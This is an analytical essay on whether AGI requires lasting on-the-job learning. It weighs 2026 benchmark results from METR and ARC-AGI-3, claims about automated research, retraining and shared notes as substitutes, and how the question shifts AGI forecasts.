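The results of 2026 come from models that aren't publicly known to update their weights for each user. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates how long a task can take a skilled person before a model's success rate falls to 50%. It calls this length the model's time horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. In May 2026, METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR gave only a lower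 bound because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. As of early October, it didn't appear to have published a figure for GPT-6 Astra.

A sixteen-hour horizon is two working days. Six months of work is about 1,000 hours, or 62 times as long, so horizons would have to double about six times to reach it. Recent estimates of the doubling time are around four months, which would bring horizons to six months of work in the spring of 2028. With a doubling time of seven months, which fits 2019 to 2025, that would happen in late 2029.

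This extrapolation is limited evidence about learning on the job, because METR's tasks are self-contained and the people it times are skilled but new to the particular task. A system with a 1,000-hour horizon could finish a huge project from a written brief, but these tasks don't test whether it could do a one-hour task better because of what it learned months earlier, as an experienced employee can. However, nobody can finish a 1,000-hour project without learning from the first 900 hours, so a frozen model with that horizon would need some way to learn during the project.

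ARC-AGI-3 tests learning more directly, using small games that come without instructions. The player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then apply this to later and harder levels of the same game. People can solve all the games, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with them. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness, which it treats as the like-for-like figure. The best model in March scored about 0.5%.

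This is close to what Chollet means by intelligence, and a model with frozen weights now does it fairly well. On a second harness, with features OpenAI designed for managing the context, Astra scored 99.9% on the same day. The two scores differed because of how the software handled the model's context, so at least over the length of a game, better context management produced a gain that one might have expected only from better learning.

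By Chollet's own reasoning, though, part of the rise since March could reflect skill gained from training data rather than greater intelligence, because developers could train models on thousands of similar games once the format was public. The games are also short, so a player has to retain what it learns from one level to the next but doesn't have to remember it a week later. The ARC Prize Foundation doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI.

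### Automated research and the people still involved

Research is a harder test, because a good project runs for months and researchers have to build on what failed earlier. In *Research acceleration*, from September 2026, OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Anthropic reported the same month that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

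Anthropic and OpenAI both measured themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. People supervise the share of the work that Claude leads. At OpenAI, people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that took four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

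An independent check was less favourable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. The check covered only two cases, and stronger models have come out since.

None of this shows why people had to step in. Someone might intervene because the agent lacked judgement, because it needed permission, or because it didn't know something everyone on the team had learned in the spring. Only the last is a failure of lasting learning. OpenAI's reasons for intervening, if published, would be better evidence about the need for continual learning than another rise in the success rate.

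There is almost no direct evidence on jobs that last months. The closest is from Continual Learning Bench, whose jobs are far shorter. The best frozen system there captured about a quarter of the improvement available from experience. So the results of 2026 make it implausible that a system needs lasting learning to do expert work for a day or two, but they are not yet much evidence about the work the PhD student couldn't do.

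### Retraining and shared notes as substitutes

A frozen model also doesn't stay in use for long. Anthropic released several new models between February and August, so the rise from under 1% to 26% came from training successors, not from one Claude remembering its work.

Transformer calls this an expensive and slow way to learn, and compares it to a driver who has to relearn driving from the first lesson in order to add parallel parking. The cost matters less when millions of customers share it. Whether the pace is fast enough depends on how quickly a person would improve in the same job. Suppose a model does a job at level F and gains m per month through new releases, while a new employee starts at a lower level P and gains r per month. The employee catches up after

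months = (F − P) / (r − m)

Patel's ratings of models' work for his podcast give a rough idea of m. They rose from 5 out of 10 in June 2025 to about 7 in February 2026, or a quarter of a point a month, although the models learned nothing about him in that time. If a new editor starts at 4 and gains half a point a month, she needs 12 months to catch up with a model that starts at 7 and keeps gaining a quarter of a point a month. She would need six months if the model stood still. If new releases also improved the model by half a point a month, she would never catch up. Patel's ratings are casual and the editor is invented, so the numbers only illustrate how a system that never learns on the job could still outperform people who do.

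Retraining can't supply knowledge that exists only inside one firm, but shared notes can supply some of it, and they are easier to pass on than human memories. When one copy of the assistant finds out that the parent company's software rejects dollars, it can write this down for every other copy in the firm to read before its next task. Human employees have to tell each other, and each new employee starts from the beginning.

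Patel objects that even if a model became an Einstein through experience in its context, everything it learned would be "ephemeral" unless it got back into the weights. This is wrong if the model can explain what it found, because others can then learn it from text, as physicists learn relativity from textbooks. The objection does hold for skill that is both specific to one workplace and hard to put into words, such as an editor's feel for one audience, because neither retraining nor notes would supply it. The view that lasting learning is replaceable assumes that there is little such skill, or that a model can pick it up from examples in a long context. That seems likely for a finance department, but less likely for a film editor or for someone who has to win the trust of the same ten clients over several years.

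### How the question moves forecasts

A forecaster's date for AGI depends on how likely lasting learning is to be a requirement, as well as on when it will arrive. A simple version is

P(AGI) = P(rest) × (1 − q × (1 − L))

Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance that everything else AGI needs will be ready by a certain year and, if it is, a 40% chance that lasting learning will be ready too. The chance of AGI by that year is then 60% if AGI doesn't require lasting learning, 24% if it does, and 42% if the forecaster thinks the two are equally likely. Two people who agree on every technical prediction could therefore report 60% and 24% because they disagree about whether AGI requires lasting learning.

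Some forecasters explicitly link lasting learning to when general intelligence will arrive. Kokotajlo gave even odds of human-like learning on the job by 2028 and Patel by 2032, and their disagreement was mainly about L. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel that AGI was about a decade away and listed the lack of continual learning as one of several gaps. Khoja and Hiscott treat memory storage as a requirement and the only gap that needs a breakthrough, yet Khoja gives even odds of a near-complete score by the end of 2028. A forecaster who considers lasting learning necessary will predict a late date only if they also expect it to be hard to achieve.

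Most surveys have no separate question about lasting learning. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute gives a median date for AGI of 2050 among its experts and 2047 among people with a strong forecasting record, if AGI arrives this century. To meet its demanding definition of AGI, a system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. That includes jobs people take years to master, so the need for lasting learning may be making the forecasts later, but so may many other things. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median in July 2026 was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the "first general AI system".

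An older survey shows how much wording can matter. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* cites its median forecasts of 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. If a job is just a set of tasks, those dates shouldn't be 69 years apart. Some respondents may have expected laws and customs to delay automation, and some may have reacted only to the different phrasing. But the gap would also make sense if respondents thought that doing a job involves more than completing its tasks one at a time.

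Recent results from METR and ARC Prize are therefore a good reason to forecast AGI sooner if it is defined by performance on tasks. They are a much weaker reason if the definition requires learning that lasts for months, because a model can do well on both tests and still retain nothing the next day.
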